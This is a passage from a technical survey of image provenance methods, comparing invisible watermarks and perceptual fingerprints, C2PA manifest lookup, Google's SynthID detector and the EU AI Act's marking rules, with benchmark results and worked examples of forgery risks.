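can break the match. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so R is zero when only half of the comparisons match. Sun and colleagues reached an R of about 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the picture measures 224 × 224 pixels, that corresponds to a PSNR of 62 dB. The benchmark's faintest attacks, at 47.3 dB, were much larger changes, so the measured success rates say more about DualShield's practical value than the guarantee does.

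A registry could hardly run dozens of noisy comparisons against each of ten million entries, but it could do so for a shortlist. It would have to store either the pictures or many noisy fingerprints of each picture. Invisibly changing photographs before publication can't help with those already in circulation.

### Keeping the detector private

To protect SynthID, Google relies heavily on restricting access. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make black-box attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale. If the decoder runs only on Google's servers, Google can limit queries, see who is making them, and update the decoder when a new attack appears. The encoder is harder to fix because pictures with the old watermark are already in circulation.

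Gowal and colleagues consider watermark removal so easy when the decoder is public that the defender should concentrate on preventing forgery. Their experiments cover ordinary changes such as crops and filters, so they don't show how much protection the restrictions provide. A private decoder is also a poor fit for provenance lookup, because a browser could no longer check pictures by itself and the public would have to trust the decoder's operator.

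### Checking the watermark against a signed fingerprint

To catch copied watermarks, the three-pillar scheme compares the picture's fingerprint with the one in the signed manifest. Gowal and colleagues suggest a similar rule, requiring a picture to carry the right payload and match a stored fingerprint.

The benchmark's forgery results suggest that PDQ would be harder to forge than SSCD in this check. If the manifest contains an SSCD descriptor, the propagandist can copy the watermark onto the dam picture and then alter the picture until its descriptor is close to that of the flood photograph. With PDQ, the second step would rarely work without visible damage. The best fingerprint for finding a record may therefore not be the best one for confirming it. But PDQ would also reject many genuine copies that have been cropped, so software shouldn't treat a failed check as proof of forgery. Kazempourradi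 and colleagues attacked each fingerprint separately and did not test forging a watermark and a fingerprint together.

According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), the C2PA specification acknowledges the risk of such collisions. The signature on the fingerprint can also fail. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that software can conform to C2PA without checking whether the signer's certificate has been revoked, so a thief with a stolen key could sign a new manifest with a fingerprint that matches the forgery.

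MetaSeal builds the check into the watermark by signing a description of the picture's content and hiding the signature in the pixels, where anyone can verify it with a public key. If someone copies the mark onto the dam picture, the signature is still valid but describes a flooded street. However, a digital signature is long and useless unless the decoder reads every bit correctly. Zhou and colleagues report perfect extraction with a payload 88 times larger than that of the methods they compared, but they claim robustness to changes such as compression only "to a certain extent".

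## How much do a watermark and a fingerprint recover together?

The case for using both methods depends on each recovering many of the copies the other misses. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this by applying both to the same pictures. They marked registered product photographs with TrustMark-Q at its default strength, then applied the 35 changes from their retrieval test to the marked copies. They counted the watermark as successful if the decoder returned the correct 61-bit identifier, and the fingerprint as successful if the true original ranked first and passed the retrieval test's main threshold.

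TrustMark's identifier was readable in 62% of the copies, and DINOv2-S identified 61%. At least one of the two succeeded for 69%, so adding the fingerprint raised recovery by only seven percentage points.

### Why the failures overlap

If the two methods failed independently, the share of copies that at least one of them recovers would be

1 − (1 − 0.62) · (1 − 0.61) = 0.85.

If TrustMark and DINOv2-S failed independently, both would fail for 15% of copies, but in the test both failed for 31%. TrustMark's identifier was readable in about 90% of the copies that DINOv2-S identified, but in only about 20% of those it missed.

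The watermark's and fingerprint's failures overlap because success depends mostly on how someone changed the picture. Suppose there are 20 kinds of change, and each method always survives exactly 12 of them. If 11 of those 12 are the same for both methods, together they survive 13 kinds, or 65%. If their failures were independent, they would together survive 84%.

Both methods also analyse the whole frame, so a screenshot in which the photograph fills only part of the frame defeats both.

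The table shows the results for other fingerprints. TrustMark's own rate is 62% in every row, and the last column applies the formula above.

| Fingerprint | Fingerprint succeeds | Both succeed | At least one succeeds | Same, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | 76% | 60% | 78% | 91% |
| SSCD | 68% | 58% | 72% | 88% |
| DINOv2-S | 61% | 55% | 69% | 85% |
| DINOv2-S, reduced to 256 bits with a secret key | 51% | 47% | 66% | 81% |
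| ISCC Image-Code (64 bits) | 47% | 43% | 66% | 80% |
| PDQ | 49% | 47% | 64% | 81% |

Adding PDQ to TrustMark raises recovery by only two points, since the crops and rotations that defeat PDQ mostly defeat TrustMark too. Adding TrustMark to the 2021 winner also raises recovery by only two points, but the watermark would still give a service that could use that model a direct lookup and a sign that a record may exist.

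### Which changes each method survives

TrustMark did better than DINOv2-S on copies with added noise, text or emoji, copies with a changed perspective, and simulated re-photographs. An emoji covers only part of the watermark, but it probably affects DINOv2 more because it adds a new object to the scene that the descriptor summarises.

DINOv2-S did better when the software added a border or a meme caption, rotated the picture by 5 degrees, or skewed it. These changes misalign the watermark, but the picture still shows the same scene. So if a website puts the flood photograph on a wide black background, the fingerprint is the better way to find its record.

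Neither method survived large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots, or pasting the picture onto another photograph. DINOv2 seems to fail on crops because of the similarity threshold. In the retrieval test it still ranked the original first for 91% of copies that kept 70% of each side, but here a high rank counts only if the similarity is also above the threshold.

A watermark that tolerates crops, such as Watermark Anything, might therefore complement DINOv2 better than TrustMark does. The benchmark didn't test that combination, and Watermark Anything's payload is short for a large registry.

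Like the earlier retrieval averages, the 69% weights every kind of change equally, so it would be higher for photographs that people mostly resize and recompress. The test included no generative edits or deliberate attacks, and adding them would probably lower the figure.

### Why the published image is the one to fingerprint

A watermark changes the picture, so it can also change the fingerprint. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared each watermarked photograph with its original, before any other change, and counted how often their fingerprints no longer matched at the operating threshold.

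| Fingerprint | Marked pictures that no longer match their unmarked original |
|---|---|
| ISCC Image-Code (64 bits) | 62.0% |
| DINOv2-S, reduced to 256 bits with a secret key | 21% |
| SSCD | 17.7% |
| 2021 challenge winner | 9% |
| DINOv2-S | 5.7% |
| PDQ | 0.3% |

The team attributes the ISCC result to border trimming, which also makes the code easy to evade. The watermark adds faint variations to a white background, which can change how much of the background the software trims. PDQ doesn't trim, and it uses coarse patterns that the watermark barely changes.

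Most of the fingerprints would probably drift less on news photographs than on product photographs. Product photographs have a lot of flat area, where the fairly large blobs in TrustMark-Q's residual stand out.

The registry can avoid the problem by storing the fingerprint of the watermarked picture. When it stored ISCC codes of the unmarked originals instead, detection of altered copies fell from 47% to 19%. The newspaper should therefore follow the three-pillar scheme and add the watermark first, then compute the fingerprint, then add the signature.

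That order is easy to break. C2PA allows a photographer to add a watermark to a finished picture with a separate tool, which signs a further manifest. If the tool copies the old fingerprint into the new manifest, the registry holds a fingerprint of the unmarked picture instead of the published one. An archive that watermarks photographs it has already registered needs new fingerprints for the same reason. If unmarked copies are also in circulation, the registry can store fingerprints of both versions under one record, but the extra entries raise the number of false matches.

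### A lookup that tries the watermark first

Collomosse and Parsons describe a browser extension that looks for a watermark and uses the identifier to fetch a manifest. With a fingerprint search as the fallback, the whole lookup for the chat group's picture could work as follows:

1. The software decodes the watermark. If error correction fails, it goes to step 4.
2. It looks up the identifier in the registry. If no record has that identifier, it goes to step 4.
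3. It fetches the manifest and compares the fingerprint stored there with one computed from the picture. If they are close enough, it shows the record as a candidate. If not, it has a conflict to resolve.
4. It searches the registry by fingerprint. If the best match passes the threshold, it shows that record as a candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no record.

For a fingerprint in the form of a vector, the comparison in step 3 is

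‖φ_q − φ_ref‖ ≤ R,

where φ_q comes from the picture, φ_ref is the stored fingerprint and R is the largest distance allowed. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that the two lie within R of each other, which keeps φ_ref hidden from the verifier. This would also make it harder to link separate manifests by comparing their fingerprints.

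Step 2 filters out TrustMark's false detections. On unmarked, unregistered pictures that had gone through the same changes, the decoder returned a valid codeword in 2.71% of 18,000 attempts. The team didn't compare these false identifiers with the registered ones, but a chance match is extremely unlikely.

A false identifier can still do harm if the software accepts it and skips the fingerprint search. TrustMark fails on 38% of registered copies. If its decoder returns false identifiers as often for these as for unmarked pictures, about 1% of all registered copies would get one, including some that the fingerprint could have identified.

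### What the extra coverage costs

The 69% is coverage, the share of copies for which at least one method gave the right answer. Kazempourradi and colleagues could count these copies because they knew the right answers, but a working service has to decide which result to believe without knowing them. The researchers did not measure how often a service would decide correctly.

The earlier results give a rough estimate of how many wrong records a fingerprint fallback would add. In the example of the browser that looks up 10,000 pictures, only 100 of them registered, assume that all 100 were watermarked. The watermark alone would recover about 62 records and return almost no wrong ones. Adding DINOv2-S as a fallback would raise the number recovered to about 69, but the search would also return about 66 wrong records for the 9,900 unregistered pictures.

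If 5,000 of the pictures were registered, the fallback would add about 350 correct records and 34 wrong ones. The fallback therefore suits a fact-checker who has reason to think a record exists better than a browser that checks every picture on a page. Registries whose pictures are less alike would return fewer wrong records.

Collomosse and Parsons pass every fingerprint match through a second network that compares the two pictures. They call this step essential for excluding false matches at scale, but they report no error rates for it. The second network might reduce the 66 wrong records. The geometric check in the benchmark removed only about four in ten.

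### When the answers conflict

The comparison in step 3 can fail because someone copied the flood photograph's watermark onto the fabricated dam picture. It can also fail because the picture is a genuine copy that a reader cropped heavily, or because the manifest holds the fingerprint of the unmarked version. The distance alone doesn't show which of these happened, so the software could also run the full search. If that finds no better match, it could show the newspaper's record with a warning that the picture doesn't match it.

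The fingerprint search may return a different record from the one the watermark identifies. Suppose the propagandist copied the newspaper's watermark onto a dam photograph that another agency had registered. The watermark would lead to the newspaper's record and the fingerprint to the agency's. The fingerprint is more credible here because it describes what the picture shows, but software that always preferred it would also accept forged fingerprints. A person should therefore compare the picture with both records.

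An attacker can also make both the watermark and the fingerprint match the wrong record. C2PA describes an attacker who makes the original watermark unreadable, embeds a new one and registers a new manifest. If the propagandist did this to the flood photograph, the comparison in step 3 would succeed, because the propagandist would have computed the stored fingerprint from that same picture. C2PA relies on the viewer to notice that the manifest has an unexpected signer.

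A full fingerprint search would probably also find the newspaper's record, if the software searches the registry that holds it. A lookup that stops after the first success would miss that record. For important pictures, running the search seems worth the added risk of false matches even when the watermark has already led to a record.

The file may carry a manifest that conflicts with the recovered one. If the propagandist replaces the newspaper's manifest with a newly signed one but leaves the watermark, the new manifest can be valid while the watermark still leads to the newspaper's manifest. C2PA suggests comparing the two manifests. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* points out that a valid manifest can claim human authorship for a picture that an AI model made. Software that accepts any valid manifest would never check for the contradiction.

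One identifier can lead to several records. Adobe instructs developers to retrieve the manifests for every match to a TrustMark identifier. C2PA's lookup interface returns up to ten matches by default, each with an optional score from 0 to 100. A score of 90 from one fingerprint may not mean the same as 90 from another, so the software needs a tested threshold for each method.

### Why the same file can decode differently on two computers

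Kazempourradi and colleagues found that watermark decoding sometimes gives different results on different machines, although a lookup should give the same result on all of them. They decoded 13 files on both a server with an AMD processor and an Apple laptop. Twelve were versions of three video clips marked with Video Seal, and one was a JPEG photograph marked with TrustMark-Q.

Video Seal's decoder sets each bit by whether a score is positive or negative. Scores differed by up to 0.89 between the two machines, which changed one or two of the 256 bits in two of the video files. Both files had been watermarked at a very high strength, at which some scores were already close to zero.

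The cause was the colour conversion that runs before the neural network. Video files store colour as one brightness value and two colour values, a format called YUV, and the software converts these to red, green and blue before decoding the watermark. Both machines read identical YUV values from each file but produced slightly different red, green and blue values, even though they used the same version of the conversion library.

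To confirm this, the team saved the converted frames from each machine and decoded both sets on both machines. With identical frames, the two machines' scores agreed to within 0.00003. When one machine decoded the other's frames instead of its own, its scores changed by up to 0.92.

Two wrong bits out of 256 hardly matter when checking for an expected payload, but they would make an exact lookup fail with Video Seal, which has no error-correcting code. TrustMark's error-correcting code could repair them. No bits changed in the one photograph in the test.

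JPEG files also store brightness and colour separately, so photographs could in principle have the same problem. The team compared fingerprints on two machines and found that learned descriptors differed only by rounding, but this test wouldn't have revealed the problem because it used PNG files, which store red, green and blue directly. For watermarks, the team recommends a colour conversion that works identically on every machine, or a decoder that reads the YUV values directly.

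## How do standards, deployed services and law use these methods?

A lookup like the one in the previous section works between companies only if they agree on how to describe a watermark or fingerprint and where to send a query. According to Digimarc's *C2PA 2.1* (2024), version 2.1 of the C2PA standard addressed this by adding a manifest entry that describes the watermark, a list of supported algorithms, and a web interface for retrieving lost manifests. Digimarc sells watermarking and, with Adobe, led the task force behind these additions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, keeps all three.

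### What the manifest records

The manifest entry is called a soft-binding assertion. Google's *soft binding assertion.proto* (2026), an open-source definition of the version 2.4 format, requires the assertion to name the algorithm and its version and to list one or more blocks. Each block has a value (the watermark's identifier or the fingerprint) and a scope, the part of the content that the value covers. In a video, the scope can be a time range. Optional fields hold the algorithm's settings and its developer's contact details.

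Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard allows any number of soft bindings in a manifest but at most one hard binding. For the flood photograph, the newspaper could therefore write one soft-binding assertion with the TrustMark identifier and another with the ISCC code.

When a platform strips the manifest, it also removes the assertion. The chat group's software then can't tell from the file which watermark the newspaper used, so it has to try the decoders it knows. The assertion is still useful in the registry's copy, where the registry can index it and the verifier can use its signed fingerprint for comparison.

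### How software retrieves a record

C2PA's web interface, the Soft Binding Resolution API, looks up manifests in two requests. The first finds the identifiers of matching manifests, and the second fetches a manifest by its identifier. By default, the second request returns the whole chain of manifests, so the chat group would see the camera's version of the record as well as the picture desk's.

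Software can make the first request by decoding the watermark or computing the fingerprint itself, then sending only that value and the algorithm's name. It can also upload the picture and have the registry do the decoding or fingerprinting. Uploading is simpler and lets the registry keep its fingerprint model private, but the registry's operator then sees every picture that people check.

Neither request helps if the software sends it to the wrong registry. C2PA therefore also describes a shared directory, stored on a distributed ledger (a database that many parties maintain jointly). The software looks up the soft-binding value in the directory and gets the address of a registry that can resolve it. Because the directory can only look up exact values, it suits watermark identifiers, which error correction can restore exactly, much better than fingerprints, which require a search for the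 nearest value.

### The list of algorithms

On 16 September 2026, C2PA's list had 53 entries, of which Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 as watermarks and 9 as fingerprints. By 28 October, C2PA had added four more watermarks. Of the 48 watermarks then on the list, 27 can be used on images, including four variants of TrustMark, Microsoft's InvisMark, and commercial services built on Meta's Pixel Seal and Video Seal.

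Only five of the nine fingerprints cover images, and one of those is a SHA-256 hash, which can find a manifest only for an exact copy of the file. C2PA adds algorithms at their developers' request and sets no performance threshold, so a method's presence on the list doesn't show that it survives ordinary sharing.

Some of the listed watermarks also have short payloads. BlockFact's watermark carries a 32-bit lookup key derived from a hash. If these keys behave like random numbers, two records would probably share a key once the registry held about 77,000 records. ImmoStory, which makes AI-generated property videos, uses Video Seal's 256 bits more cautiously, with 64 reserved for a public constant that lets a decoder reject unmarked videos and the other 192 used as the identifier.

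Nine of the 57 entries on the list give the address of a lookup service. Adobe's and Digimarc's entries don't, so software that finds one of their watermarks has to get the address from elsewhere. Google has no entry.

### Adobe's lookup and the demonstration with Digimarc

Adobe's service uses a watermark and a fingerprint in the same query. In Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, a guide for developers, the software first decodes the TrustMark watermark's identifier. It then uploads the picture, names Adobe's image fingerprint as the search method, and adds the identifier as a hint. The service returns the identifiers of matching manifests, which the software fetches. In the guide's example, the similarity score field is empty, so the software couldn't use it to judge how close the match was.

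Adobe uses TrustMark-P, which is less visible than TrustMark-Q but loses more bits. The guide's example also uses the mode that corrects up to four bit errors instead of the default five. That mode carries seven more data bits but would recover slightly fewer identifiers.

Dozens of incompatible watermarks are in use, but a browser can't simply run every decoder on every picture, because many decoders are proprietary and each one adds false detections. If 27 decoders each fired on 1% of unmarked pictures, independently of one another, about 24% of unmarked pictures would trigger at least one.

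The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* describes how Adobe and Digimarc demonstrated a way for a browser to find the right watermark decoder. The picture carries two watermarks. One identifies the picture, and the other, an open-source TrustMark, is a signpost to the company whose technology made the first. The browser reads the signpost, loads the matching decoder, and retrieves the manifest from that company. Both companies tested the process with their browser extensions.

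The lookup needs both marks, so the signpost adds a second point of failure. TrustMark-Q's identifier was readable in 62% of the altered copies in the previous section. If two marks each survived at that rate, both would be readable in 62% of copies at best, and in 38% if they failed independently. The true figure would probably be closer to 62%, since the same crops and rotations tend to make many watermarks unreadable. The announcement doesn't report recovery rates or how visible the two marks are together.

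### Why Google adds SynthID after generation

Google puts the SynthID-Image watermark on all its AI-generated pictures. The watermark is mainly meant to disclose that a picture came from an AI model, and it doesn't by itself lead to a manifest.

Mainly for practical reasons, Gowal and colleagues at Google chose a separate encoder that marks the finished picture instead of building the mark into the image generator, as Tree-Ring and Stable Signature do. A built-in watermark depends on one generator's design, so every new model might need its own detector. A separate encoder works with all of them, and engineers can update it or switch it off without changing the generator. They can also check for visible damage more easily, because they can compare each picture with and without the mark.

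Detection speed also mattered because Google expects to run the decoder far more often than the encoder, for instance on pictures in web search and social media. Some built-in watermarks require the detector to run the diffusion process backwards, which is too slow for such frequent use. However, a separate encoder always alters the picture slightly and takes extra time after generation. The team aims to keep this delay below 10% of the generation time.

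The training goal differs from the three-term loss described earlier in one important respect. The networks also learn from unmarked pictures. With f for the encoder, g for the detector, τ for a random distortion and ℓ for the classification loss, training minimises the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

The first term penalises missed watermarks, and the second penalises false detections. The condition limits the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture.

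SynthID's decoder has one output that indicates whether a watermark is present and others that give the payload's bits. Google uses the payload to distinguish between the models, customers and services that share the watermark. A check for AI origin often doesn't need the payload. TrustMark instead reports a watermark whenever error correction succeeds, which caused the false detections described earlier.

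### When the detector abstains

A threshold for SynthID can't come from the expected-payload test, because someone who checks an unknown picture has no payload to expect. Gowal and colleagues also distrust calculations that treat decoded bits as fair coin flips. They propose to compare each picture's detection score with the scores of n unmarked pictures, the calibration set, and to compute

ρ₀ = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

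Suppose the calibration set has 9,999 unmarked pictures and only four of them score as high as the flood photograph. Then ρ₀ is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If the detector reports a watermark only when ρ₀ is at most 0.1%, it will wrongly report one in no more than about 0.1% of unmarked pictures. This assumes that the pictures people check resemble the calibration set. If they don't, engineers can update the set.

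A second value, ρ₁, is calculated in the same way from marked pictures that score no higher than the one in question. The picture is unlikely to be unmarked if ρ₀ is very low, and unlikely to be marked if ρ₁ is very low. When the score would be plausible for either kind, the detector can abstain. Abstaining lets Google limit both false detections and missed watermarks, but it leaves some pictures undecided. The detector can also abstain on the payload if several payloads in use fit the decoded bits.

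The smallest possible value of ρ₀ is 1/(n + 1), so strict limits require many unmarked pictures. A limit of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

### Google's results

The paper tests SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. SynthID-O hides 136 bits in a 512 × 512-pixel picture. The team marked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 kinds of change, and set each watermark's detection threshold to allow 0.1% false positives. The table shows the share of marked pictures detected when each change was at its most severe.

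| Kind of change | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything | Video Seal | TrustMark-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 99.7% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 68.8% |
| Colour | 100% | 84.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Geometric (crops, rotations and similar) | 100% | 76.0% | 51.7% | 25.8% |
| Several changes combined | 98.1% | 56.0% | 31.2% | 21.5% |

SynthID's lead is largest on geometric and combined changes, where most open watermarks fail. However, Google ran the tests, chose the changes and trained SynthID on a wide range of similar ones, so the lead may be smaller on changes Google didn't anticipate. The comparison also omits Pixel Seal, which does better than Video Seal on geometric changes.

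Detecting a watermark is also weak evidence that its payload is intact. Under the most severe combined changes, SynthID-O decoded 89.5% of the 136 bits correctly, leaving about 14 wrong. With that many errors, Google could often tell that the picture carried SynthID, but might not be able to tell which customer or model it came from. The test did not use error correction, which would reduce this problem.

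To measure visibility, the Google team collected 10,000 ratings for each watermark by showing people AI-generated pictures, either marked or unmarked, and asking them to report any flaws they saw. SynthID-O increased the rate of reported flaws the least, followed by Video Seal, InvisMark and Watermark Anything. TrustMark-Q did well on computed measures such as PSNR but poorly in these ratings, so a high PSNR is weak evidence that viewers won't notice a mark. During development, the team also compared pairs of pictures side by side and aimed for a watermark that its own members could pick out only 40% to 60% of the time.

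### The public detector

In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues reported that SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames, and that only selected testers could use Google's detection service. By May 2026, Google counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos. Google announced a public website for checking files on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Rijo (2026) reports that the site had opened the day before, in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

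The site recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. It accepts images, video and audio. Google deletes uploads after the check but keeps a signature of each one for 24 hours. The site limits the number of checks per day and bans automated bulk queries, which hinders attackers but also prevents a newspaper from using it to screen every picture it receives.

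A positive result means that an AI model from one of the participating companies probably generated or edited the file. It doesn't show how much of the picture is synthetic. If someone used such a model to add a car to the flood photograph, the detector could give the same result as for an entirely generated picture of a flood.

A negative result means only that the detector did not confidently find a watermark. The picture may be a real photograph, or it may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID or hadn't yet adopted it. Heavy editing or compression may also have destroyed the mark. Because the site reports only two results for images, "not detected" probably also covers cases where the detector described in the paper would abstain.

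Suppose that half the pictures a fact-checker examines are AI-generated, and that 40% of those come from the four companies. Out of every 100 pictures, even a perfect detector would flag only 20, and 30 of the remaining 80 would be AI-generated. A negative result would therefore lower the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 50% to 37.5%.

False positives could also matter, because Google says people make a million verification requests a day across its products. If all of these concerned unmarked files and the false-positive rate were 0.1%, as in the paper's tests, there would be about 1,000 false detections a day. The live service may use a stricter threshold. Google acknowledges that false detections happen in very rare cases. However, Rijo found no accuracy rates in the site's documents, and the figures Rijo cites come from Google's tests of SynthID-O.

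### When the record and the watermark contradict each other

A picture can have a valid manifest that describes ordinary editing, while its watermark shows that it came from an AI model. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, a study from March 2026, calls this the Integrity Clash. The propagandist could produce one without breaking any cryptography, by generating the dam picture with an AI service, opening it in software that supports C2PA, and signing a manifest that mentions only an edit. The manifest would still be valid because C2PA doesn't require signers to declare that a picture is AI-generated.

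The study sorts pictures into four groups by what a verifier finds:

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | No evidence of origin | Probably AI-generated |
| Valid manifest | Ordinary signed picture | Consistent if the manifest declares AI generation, contradictory if it doesn't |

The researchers generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and added a Pixel Seal watermark where the test called for one. They signed some with a manifest that declared the AI model, and others with a manifest that named a fictitious photo editor and omitted the field for the picture's source. They also made 1,500 contradictory examples from copies compressed, cropped by 10%, or put through a simulated screenshot before signing.

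The proposed check validates the manifest, looks for a declaration of AI generation, tests for the watermark, and flags a contradiction if the watermark is present but the declaration is missing. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

The experiment shows that the contradiction is easy to produce and that the logic of the check works, but the perfect score overstates how well the check would do in public use. The verifier was given the watermark and payload to expect, and needed 75% of the 256 bits to match. A match that close is extremely unlikely to happen by chance, and Pixel Seal survives changes this mild. All the test images come from the same 500 pictures, so by the calculation used for the watermark benchmark, the true error rate could be as high as 0.7%. A public verifier would have to look for many watermarks from different companies, including some, like SynthID, whose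 detectors it can't run in bulk.

The researchers also signed the manifests with a certificate they had made themselves, because they were concerned with the missing declaration, not the signer's identity. Anyone who checks these manifests against C2PA's list of trusted signers would therefore have a separate reason to doubt them. The study doesn't measure how often trusted editing software would sign such a record.

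A contradiction doesn't prove deceit either. A photographer might remove a dust spot with an AI tool that watermarks its output, then crop the picture in software that records only the crop. The check would flag an almost entirely genuine photograph. It seems safer for the software to show both findings and let a person judge than to label the picture fake.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to companies that provide systems for generating synthetic images, audio, video or text. As Kazempourradi and colleagues summarise it, these companies must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It gave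 providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

The duty covers AI-generated and AI-manipulated material, not photographs in general. A company whose AI model redraws the newspaper's flood photograph has to mark the result, but the newspaper doesn't have to mark the original. The mark has to reveal that AI was involved, but it need not lead to a full provenance history.

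The Act doesn't name a technique. A watermark fits the requirement directly, and so does signed metadata while it stays attached to the file. A fingerprint alone seems a poor fit because it leaves the output unmarked. Some companies already combine methods. In C2PA's list, for example, ImmoStory describes its watermark as a second marking layer for Article 50(2), alongside the signed manifest.

The Act also doesn't set a minimum survival rate or a maximum error rate. TrustMark-Q keeps nearly all its bits after JPEG compression but fails when someone crops the picture to 70% of its width and height. A provider could call that robust because most shared pictures are only compressed, while a regulator could disagree because cropping is common. Reliability is also open to interpretation, since a provider could quote a high detection rate without saying how often its detector flags unmarked pictures.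 To compare such claims, a regulator would need to specify which changes to test, how severe they should be, and the false-positive rate at which to measure detection.

Interoperability is hard to judge from a single product, because a provider's decoder may work perfectly on its own output, but a platform that receives images from many providers needs to know which decoder to run. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites an audit in which only 38% of the AI image generators surveyed had adequate watermarking. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* warns that relying on C2PA too early could mislead both policymakers and users. A provider that attaches only a signed manifest may meet the marking requirement when the file leaves its servers, but the first upload to a social platform can remove the manifest.
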